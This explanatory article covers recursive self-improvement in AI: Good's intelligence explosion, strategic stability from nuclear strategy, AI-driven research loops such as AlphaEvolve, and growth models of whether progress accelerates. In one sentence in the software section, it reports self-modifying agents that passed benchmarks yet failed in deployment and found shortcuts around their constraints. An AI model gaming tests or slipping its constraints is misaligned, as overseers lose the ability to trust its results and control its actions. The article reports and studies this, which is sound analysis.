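# Recursive self-improvement in AI and strategic stability

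## What do recursive self-improvement and strategic stability mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more in turn. Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival has a strong reason to strike first or to race for an advantage. Both ideas date from the early Cold War, the first from computer science and the second from nuclear strategy. They are now connected because AI companies use their own models to build better ones. If each model speeds up work on the next, capability could rise fast enough to shift power between companies or states before rivals can adjust, and a rival who expects this has a reason to act before it happens.

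### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

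Alan Turing had said something similar in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes his expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good added a specific mechanism by which machines could surpass humans quickly, and Muehlhauser traces its first version to 1959.

B. V. Bowden remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He presented this as a guess, but much depends on it. His argument shows that a better designer can design a better machine, but not how much better or how long the work would take.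 Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the explosion depends on repeating the step, with one system making a second and the second making a third. If every step brought half the gain of the step before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first.

Good expected it to take time for machines to start designing machines. Until then, he thought the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines working very closely together, with the machines supplying speed and accuracy and the people supplying imagination. This fairly describes how AI companies worked in the mid-2020s.

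### Three things that share the name

People now use "recursive self-improvement" for both Good's endpoint and the partnership that precedes it, which causes a lot of confusion. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer ran into this in October 2026, in a working group that was supposed to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon realised that it had to define the term more clearly (Conitzer 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). Does it apply if people still do some of the steps? What if the AI does everything, and people only supply hardware and approve its proposals?

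It helps to separate three situations.

- AI helps human researchers. People choose the problem, plan the experiments and interpret the results, while AI writes code, finds bugs and runs tests.
- AI does most of the research. It designs and carries out experiments largely unaided, and people set the direction and judge what comes back.
- AI builds its successor alone, with no human work at any stage. This is full recursive self-improvement.

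Statements that seem to conflict are often about different items on this list. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term there as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier that year, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Because they use the term differently, the two companies need not disagree about any fact. Forethought deliberately applies it to the whole range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and even to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. This broad usage is more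 convenient, as long as "full" marks the case where humans do none of the work.

The word "self" is also misleading, because recursive self-improvement doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the improvement process refers back to itself, and notes that the resulting system may be entirely new.

Self-improving systems also differ in who checks the work, which is a separate question from who does it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts the methods by who validates an improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic test may validate changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may validate and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe automatic tests under human audit, and the systems in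 them improve against a fixed outside standard. Few systems also revise the standard. However, the survey covers only published work, and the most advanced practice is inside companies that publish selectively.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To develop one, researchers start with ideas for changing the network's structure, training data, or training method. They test these ideas on small models first, because a full-sized training run costs too much to repeat for each idea. They then combine the changes that worked and bet that these will also work in a full-sized model.

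In the main training run, many thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting text and other data. The model then trains on tasks such as programming problems, and a grading system rewards its better attempts. Developers test the result for skill, dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and fix the problems they can before releasing it.

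*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment. The report covers a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government and academia. Internal deployment completes the loop, because the model that comes out of one round of development becomes a tool in the next. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than a person could have built alone.

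Toner and colleagues divide the work of AI research between engineers and scientists, roughly as companies do. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and assemble data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. AI has progressed faster in the engineering work. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but the company said its models were still far behind skilled people at choosing goals. Whether the self-improvement loop can run without people depends on whether that gap closes.

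### Compute and software

A developer can get more out of AI in two ways. It can use more compute, meaning more or better chips running for longer, or it can improve the software through better algorithms, data or training methods, so that the same chips achieve more.

Gains from better algorithms and more chips multiply. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run, every year for five years, while the number of AI chips produced has doubled roughly every year. If a data centre runs 1,000 copies of a model, a year of software progress at that rate would let it run 3,000 on the same chips, and doubling the chips as well would let it run 6,000. The developer could use the gain for a smarter model instead of more copies.

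Adding compute requires chip factories, buildings, power supplies and very large sums of money, all of which take time and most of which outsiders can see. A better algorithm is information, so a company that has one can apply it to every chip it owns within days or weeks, with no visible change. The fastest scenarios are therefore "software-only", meaning that AI researchers improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Software progress still depends partly on compute, because researchers need it to test new algorithms, and Toner and colleagues list access to compute among the things that could hold automated research back.

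### Strategic stability

Nuclear strategists developed the idea of stability by asking how two states that did not want a war might still start one. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, credits the first full account to Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), Schelling argued that fear of an attack can itself create pressure to attack. If one side's nuclear weapons can destroy the other's, striking first may bring a real advantage, and each side knows that the other knows this.

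Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its enemy is about to strike. If the enemy struck first, the government would lose L. If the government struck first, it would still lose a smaller amount, S, because some enemy missiles would survive and be fired back. The expected loss from waiting is p × L and the loss from attacking is S, so attacking looks better whenever p is greater than S/L. If L is 100 and S is 30, a suspicion of just over 30% is enough. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's suspicion gives the other more reason to be suspicious. If S is 95, attacking looks better only when p is above 95%. Real governments weigh many other things, but a higher S/L makes the situation more stable because it gives each side less reason to strike first.

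Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, keeps S close to L. States obtain it by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state has missile submarines, road-mobile missiles or both, even though mobile weapons are generally less accurate and carry less. According to the Carnegie Moscow Center, a first strike becomes pointless when both sides can retaliate in this way.

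One odd consequence is that missile defences could make a first strike more tempting. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after being struck first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, though critical of Schelling, accepts that this thinking arguably provided the intellectual basis for that year's treaties.

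Strategic stability usually has two parts. *Revisiting Strategic Stability* (Kurita) describes them as conditions between nuclear-armed adversaries: neither has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis (usually called crisis stability), and neither has an incentive to expand its nuclear arms (usually called arms-race stability). The joint US–Soviet definition of 1990, as summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), mentions only the first condition.

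Acton argues that the two parts are the same thing on different timescales. A state that fears losing its weapons to an attack can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over years. China's defence minister put the country's nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, fearing an imminent Soviet attack. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. The worry this caused about a future crisis appears to have contributed to the decision to send missiles to Cuba, which led to the Cuban missile crisis.

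Acton thinks a frightened state would be more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to start an all-out war. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) also judges limited use more likely than a disarming strike.

Acton accepts critics' long-standing complaint that wars come from political quarrels and not from the arrangement of missiles. The theory of strategic stability holds only that, once relations are bad, it is much better if nobody feels pushed to shoot first. This modest version is the one worth applying to AI. The United States and China are rivals with or without AI, so the important question is whether AI gives either of them a new reason to hurry.

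These terms apply only loosely to AI. Striking first could mean sabotaging a data centre, and building up could mean racing to automate research. The analogy is weakest for the second strike, because a state that falls behind in AI has no obvious equivalent of the missile submarine. It would have to rely on its existing forces, and analysts dispute whether advanced AI could make those vulnerable. Acton also describes a debate in China over whether the classic concept of strategic stability fits two powers of unequal strength. There is more reason to doubt that it does if one power is pulling ahead.

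### The chain of claims

Five claims connect faster AI research to a danger of conflict.

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research. It might instead get stuck on the parts that are hard to specify or grade, such as choosing which problems matter.
2. Automated research makes progress accelerate. Participants in the Georgetown workshop were divided on this. Some expected compounding gains; others expected the remaining human work to set the pace, or each advance to yield too little to drive the next.
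3. The leader's lead widens. Forethought expects a faster loop to increase the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The rival might still copy or steal the advances, or run a loop of its own.
4. The lead becomes power. Some workshop participants found it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would succeed at much else. Others thought it would need costly new data for every field, which would leave a delay between events inside a company and effects outside it.
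5. Rivals foresee the shift and act early, by racing harder or by attacking. They might also fail to notice, since a company could accelerate in secret, or they might prefer to make a deal.

Any of the five claims could be false, and the following sections test each one. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. But this figure understates the danger in one respect, because governments act on expectations. A rival convinced of the first four claims may race or strike even if they are false.

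## Through which loops does AI help to build better AI?

AI can help improve AI at every level of the technology, from the instructions a model receives to the factories that make its chips. Each level has its own loop, and the loops run at very different speeds. Forethought estimates that the time needed to go around a loop once, called the generation time, ranges from seconds for some changes to the software around a model to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines.

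| Loop | What AI improves | How the gain returns to research | Rough time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tooling | Instructions and tools around a fixed model | The same model does research tasks better | Hours or days, with testing |
| Post-training | Practice tasks, grading, training methods | The model gains skills such as programming | Weeks |
| Pretraining | Network structure, data, training code | The next base model is more capable | Months |
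| Chip design | Circuits and their layout | Each chip does more work | Years |
| Chip manufacture | Machines, processes, factories | Researchers get more chips, or better ones | Years to decades |
| Revenue | Products that customers pay for | The company buys compute and hires staff | Months to years |

### Software

An AI agent is a model plus a program, called a scaffold or harness, that passes instructions to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The scaffold is ordinary code, so a coding agent can rewrite it, test the new version and keep whichever version scores higher.

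Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built a system of this kind in 2025 with researchers at the University of British Columbia. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a family tree of agents that rewrite their own code. It raised its score by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it, on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. An agent that is better at fixing bugs should also be better at rewriting itself, so this is a real loop. However, the language model inside the agent stayed the same. Forethought expects loops like this to run out of improvements quickly, because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes a good AI researcher. The scores can also be misleading. Sakana AI has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

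Post-training, the graded practice that follows the main training run, changes the model itself. AI can write the tasks, build the graders and run the training. It can also invent training methods. In 2024, Sakana AI and its university partners had a language model write and test new ways of teaching models which answers people prefer. The best of these matched or beat the leading methods of the time. More recently, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had, on its own, post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague request. Such work forms a loop only if the resulting model, or the method used to train it, contributes to the model that does the next round of research.

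Experiments on pretraining, the main training run, can be much faster than the loop itself. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, set AI agents to improve the training of a small language model. They ran 700 experiments in two days, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI researcher’s autonomous agents ran 700 experiments in 2 days*. But a company that finds a better method this way still has to use it in a full-sized run, which takes weeks or months, before it has a better model to do research with.

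Findings from small models sometimes carry over to larger ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. The contest produced Muon, a human-designed rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training, which developers later used to train the frontier-scale models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, the contest's public record listed four recent contributions attributed to AI agents. METR warns that these are hard to interpret because the agents' training data may have included the relevant ideas.

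### Chips and factories

AI can improve chips by finding better designs for existing factories to make, or by improving the manufacturing process. Past progress suggests there is a lot to gain. 80,000 Hours cites an 18-fold rise in semiconductor investment between 1971 and 2011, during which the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, or nearly five doublings for each doubling of investment. But that progress took forty years, and a better design can't speed up research until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them.

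Manufacturing is slower still. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Forethought gives replacing that technique as its example of a loop that takes decades. AI can speed up parts of the work. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used a Google DeepMind system to make its chip-printing simulations several times faster, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). With faster simulations, engineers can try more ideas, but they still have to build the machine and find out whether it works.

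More chips can also come from more factories. To build and run them without people, AI would need capable robots. 80,000 Hours argues that the speed of such a loop ultimately depends on how quickly a full set of solar panels, chip factories and robots can produce another, but nobody knows how quickly that could happen.

### Revenue

The economic loop is the most familiar, because any growing business has one. A company sells access to its models, spends the money on chips, electricity and researchers, and gets a better model that earns more. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies have grown their compute threefold to fourfold a year and their revenue fourfold to fivefold. On those figures, revenue per unit of compute has held steady or risen each year.

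The revenue loop can run even if AI does no research, since people can do the work that the revenue pays for. Fast-growing revenue is therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. The loop also depends on the supply of chips. One company can outbid another for this year's chips, but the industry as a whole can't buy more than factories produce. Higher chip prices encourage chipmakers to build more factories, so over several years the revenue loop strengthens the manufacturing loop.

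### Three types of intelligence explosion

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide the technical loops into software, chip technology and chip production. They then ask how many of these loops would have to be driven by AI before progress accelerated.

In a software explosion, better software is enough, so the company needs no new chips or factories.

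If software improvements alone are too weak, AI-driven improvements in chip technology might make up the difference. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call this combination an AI-technology explosion. It could happen without AI expanding chip production, but it would still need factories to make each new chip design, and some designs would need new equipment.

If that is still not enough, AI would also have to drive chip production, and progress would accelerate only as AI and robots built more factories and the supply chains behind them. This scenario, called a full-stack explosion, would be the slowest to start because it involves the most construction. Whether any of the three explosions would accelerate depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

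### AlphaEvolve: one trip around the loop

The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind coding agent that Substrate used. It searches for better programs, and Google has used it on the software and chips behind its own AI models.

To start a search with AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve shows Google's Gemini language models an earlier program from its database, along with other good attempts, and Gemini proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then runs the new program, records its score and starts again, building on the programs that scored well.

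One target was a kernel, a small, heavily used program that multiplies large grids of numbers while Gemini trains. Its speed depends on how it divides each multiplication into blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing them, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on Google's own AI chips. The team collected examples of multiplications that users had run, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work on, and used the other half to check that the rule worked more generally. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so speeding it up could not have cut the total by more than about 5%.

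The search also saved labour. It took days, against several months of engineering by the older method. (Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, gives the older figure as weeks.)

AlphaEvolve also improved the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs so that less capacity goes unused, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

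AlphaEvolve first contributed to chip design by removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google chip, though other design software, used later in the process, independently found the same saving. By May 2026, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing its next chips. It had also taken only two days to find better rules for managing fast-access memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

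These gains feed back into AlphaEvolve because it runs on Gemini. Cheaper training helps Google build a better Gemini, which should in turn improve AlphaEvolve's search. As evidence that a better model helps, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results got worse when they restricted it to a single small language model.

AlphaEvolve did not lead to rapid self-improvement, partly because its gains were small. Together, the 1% saving in training time and the 0.7% of recovered compute are equivalent to about 1.7% more compute. If software efficiency triples every year, as 80,000 Hours estimates, ordinary research delivers that much in less than a week. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

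One success did not lead automatically to another. Once AlphaEvolve had found a good cutting rule, there was presumably much less left to gain from that kernel, and people had to pick a new target and write a new evaluation function. A self-sustaining loop would have to find its own targets and improve the system enough in each round to make further gains in the next.

### Which parts of research are easy to automate?

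AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the answer, and the same condition separates the easy parts of AI research from the hard ones. Karpathy's experiments also met this condition. Fortune (2026) notes that his method needs a measure for the agent to optimise and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Some critics told Fortune that the method was little more than AutoML, automated search methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years.

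A reliable score lets an agent try hundreds of bad ideas with little harm, because the agent can use the score to discard them. Developers can also use the score as a reward in training, so the next model becomes better at the kind of task it measures. Forethought warns that performance may level off where no such reward exists, even if compute is unlimited.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research process into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation has gone furthest in coding the experiments. Running a small experiment may take one command, but a large training run needs people to watch for trouble and intervene, often by rules of thumb. There is little data on how well AI can do this. AI already helps to draw charts and find patterns in results. Deciding whether to believe a result is harder.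 Anthropic lists this among the things people still do better than AI, along with choosing problems and recognising a dead end.

Choosing problems is hard to automate because feedback is late and scarce. A researcher may learn only after months whether a question was worth asking, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Predictions can partly substitute for this feedback. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. This task is easier than coming up with a good idea, however.

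*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested the whole research process. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model with different tooling failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, though the failure was clear in both.

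Agents also tend to stay close to known ideas when they are trying to improve a score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several 2026 models a measurable training task and no internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The winning solutions used techniques similar to those already in the research literature.

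Anthropic argues that AI's lack of research judgement may matter less than it seems, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI could speed up research a great deal while people go on choosing the direction. That is plausible for work like kernel optimisation. But the agents got stuck on the two unpublished papers even though these addressed ordinary research questions, not new paradigms. Incremental research evidently also needs some of the judgement that AI lacked in mid-2026.

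## When does the loop speed itself up, and when does it fade?

Suppose later AI systems acquire the judgement that those agents lacked and take over all the work of improving AI software. A company could then run far more AI researchers than it has human employees, so progress would almost certainly become faster. It might not keep getting faster, because although each improvement adds to the company's research capacity, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Progress accelerates if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and fades if the difficulty grows faster.

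### The growth equation

Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency (how much a fixed amount of compute can achieve), dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.

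The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers working at the same time often try the same ideas, so λ is probably lower. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

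growth rate = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β = 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the same number of researchers can improve it at only half the previous percentage rate. As long as people do the research, a company can offset this only by hiring more of them. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence of the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

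Full automation changes what L depends on. The number of AI researchers a company can run equals its compute, K, multiplied by how efficiently its software uses that compute, so L = K × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate = c × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, A is the only variable on the right that changes. When r = λ/β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so the loop accelerates. When r is less than 1, the growth rate falls as software improves. When r equals 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate.

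This ratio also has a practical meaning, which makes it possible to estimate r before any company has automated its research. For human researchers to keep software improving at a constant rate, the rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). That happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. So r is the number of doublings of software efficiency that one doubling of research effort buys. (Some papers use the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which also has its threshold at 1 but is a different number.)

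### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), with the following results.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.4 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
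| Total time for the first ten doublings | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |

After ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, the accelerating loop is running four times as fast as the fading one. At the start, though, the two are hard to tell apart. Their second doublings differ by less than a month, and nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to be sure of a difference that small.

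The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ−β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.96 and β = 0.8, r is still 1.2, but the eleventh doubling takes two months instead of three.

Taken literally, the λ = 0.6 case ends with infinitely efficient software after about seven and a half years, which is physically impossible. Forethought shows that growth can't even approach infinity by a fixed date unless the loop's generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

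### What is r for AI software?

Eth and Davidson collected the available evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimating r requires the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. For image recognition, they relied on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that efficiency had doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and it measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

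| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. Across many kinds of algorithm, the median improvement was 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to frontier AI, and they mention preliminary work at Epoch suggesting that r for language models is at least as high.

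Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates. Better training methods, combined with better scaffolds and other improvements made after training, might double r. Software progress also gives AI new abilities, as well as making old ones need less compute, and this might double r again. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. However, this progress happened while compute was growing quickly, and researchers used the extra compute for experiments. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

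The threshold is in the middle of that range. The upward adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements, and the result depends heavily on them. If we halve the image recognition estimate to account for fixed compute, as was done for the overall range, and change nothing else, r is 0.7 and the loop fades.

A fading loop could still be fast. In one of their examples, software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Software would become about thirty times as efficient in less than a year. With r = 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth would take about five days.

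Computer chips show that a high r isn't enough to make the loop speed itself up without automation. Davidson has estimated that r was about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. But the industry had to keep hiring and spending more, because better chips didn't automate most of the work of designing their successors.

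### Weak measurements

Nobody has good data on either of the growth rates that r depends on. Counting the researchers in one field leaves out ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of the network, and this design draws heavily on work in image recognition. Counting the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research. If research has grown more slowly outside the companies than inside them, total effort has grown more slowly than the company figures suggest, and r is higher than an estimate based on those figures.

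Estimates of software progress vary just as much. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. Most such figures are averages over several years, so they can't show whether progress sped up when research effort did.

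A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by how much companies spend on it. Among the figures they cite, staff at leading companies has grown twofold to threefold a year, the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the other two thirds goes on compute, research effort has roughly tripled every year. The value of r then depends on which estimate of software progress is right:

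- 2.5-fold a year, a figure for pretraining at frontier scale, gives r = 0.8
- threefold gives r = 1.0
- sixfold gives r = 1.6
- tenfold gives r = 2.1.

All four numbers come from a period of growing compute, so they would need the same kind of downward correction that Eth and Davidson made.

There is also little reason to trust the equation's exact numbers when the research workforce grows very quickly, because nobody has observed a research field under such conditions. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but a company that automated its research might multiply its research workforce a thousandfold within weeks. With λ = 0.6, progress in the equation would immediately become 63 times as fast, however long the experiments take and even if some discoveries have to wait for others.

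More analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle the matter, but experiments could help more. A company could give randomly chosen groups of researchers different amounts of compute and compare what they discover, which would help show how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from past changes in prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Researchers could also train models with old algorithms on new data, to see how much supposed software progress is really better data. Or they could check how often an improvement found in a small model still works in a very large one, though only a handful of companies could afford to run that experiment at full scale.

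Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for their own research.

### When AI does only part of the work

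The condition r > 1 applies to a company that has automated all its research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also covers partial automation. Progress in AI capabilities sustains its own acceleration when

r × (rise in research effort from 1% more capable AI) × (rise in capability from 1% more efficient software) > 1

with both rises in per cent. In the fully automated case above, software that was 1% more efficient meant 1% more research labour, so the two rises multiplied to 1 and only r was left. If AI does only part of the research, a 1% improvement in software might add just 0.4% to research effort, and r would have to be above 2.5 for progress to accelerate.

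Cunningham and colleagues also make a first attempt to estimate the numbers, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on what companies have reported about the effect on their engineers, the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That puts the whole product at about 0.6, well below the threshold, though they see signs that it has been rising.

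This is a weak basis for reassurance. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up software progress, which is also what most needs measuring. They write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts because AI helps more with some parts of the technology than with others. A spurt would end when the parts that AI can't improve held back the total, just as the rest of Gemini's training limited what AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could save. A spurt could also end because the thing being improved approaches a natural limit. For example, a program that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast.

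Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. The wider economy would then lag behind the AI companies, as some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected.

### Spillovers between sectors

The calculation so far leaves out the chip and revenue loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) gives a general theory of networks of linked loops, in which progress in one sector can make research in another more productive.

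The theory also has a threshold at 1, but it applies to the network as a whole. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip progress by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. On its own, each sector's percentage growth rate would fall, because a 1% improvement would speed up its progress by only 0.7%. But if both sectors improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

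When the links are less symmetrical, simple addition no longer works. The general method is to put all the links into a table, or matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of every loop in the network. Davidson and colleagues show that progress accelerates when this number is above 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

An estimate of r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but the explosion would need the slower chip and revenue loops. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly because they are slower.

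### A reproduction number for AI progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same question in the way that epidemiologists study a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = (potential feedback × share that gets through) ÷ growing difficulty

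Potential feedback is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of that increase is achieved, because people or machines still have to test each idea, build it into the next model, train that model and put it to work. Growing difficulty is how much harder the gain makes the next improvement. The effects of a small gain grow from one round of development to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

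Suppose that a 1% gain in research ability could raise productivity by 1.5%, that only half of this increase is realized, and that the same gain makes further progress 0.6% harder. The reproduction number is 0.75 ÷ 0.6, or 1.25. Now suppose that AI starts to produce ideas faster than the company can check them, and the realized share falls to 30%. The reproduction number drops to 0.75, although the AI is as capable as before. Burtsev therefore regards the threshold as a property of the whole research operation, including its people, rather than a level of intelligence that a model reaches.

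Burtsev and, independently, Cunningham and colleagues derived conditions that are the same for the growth equation used here. The feedback that gets through is λ multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more efficient software, and the growing difficulty is β. With full automation and no feedback lost, the reproduction number is λ/β, or r.

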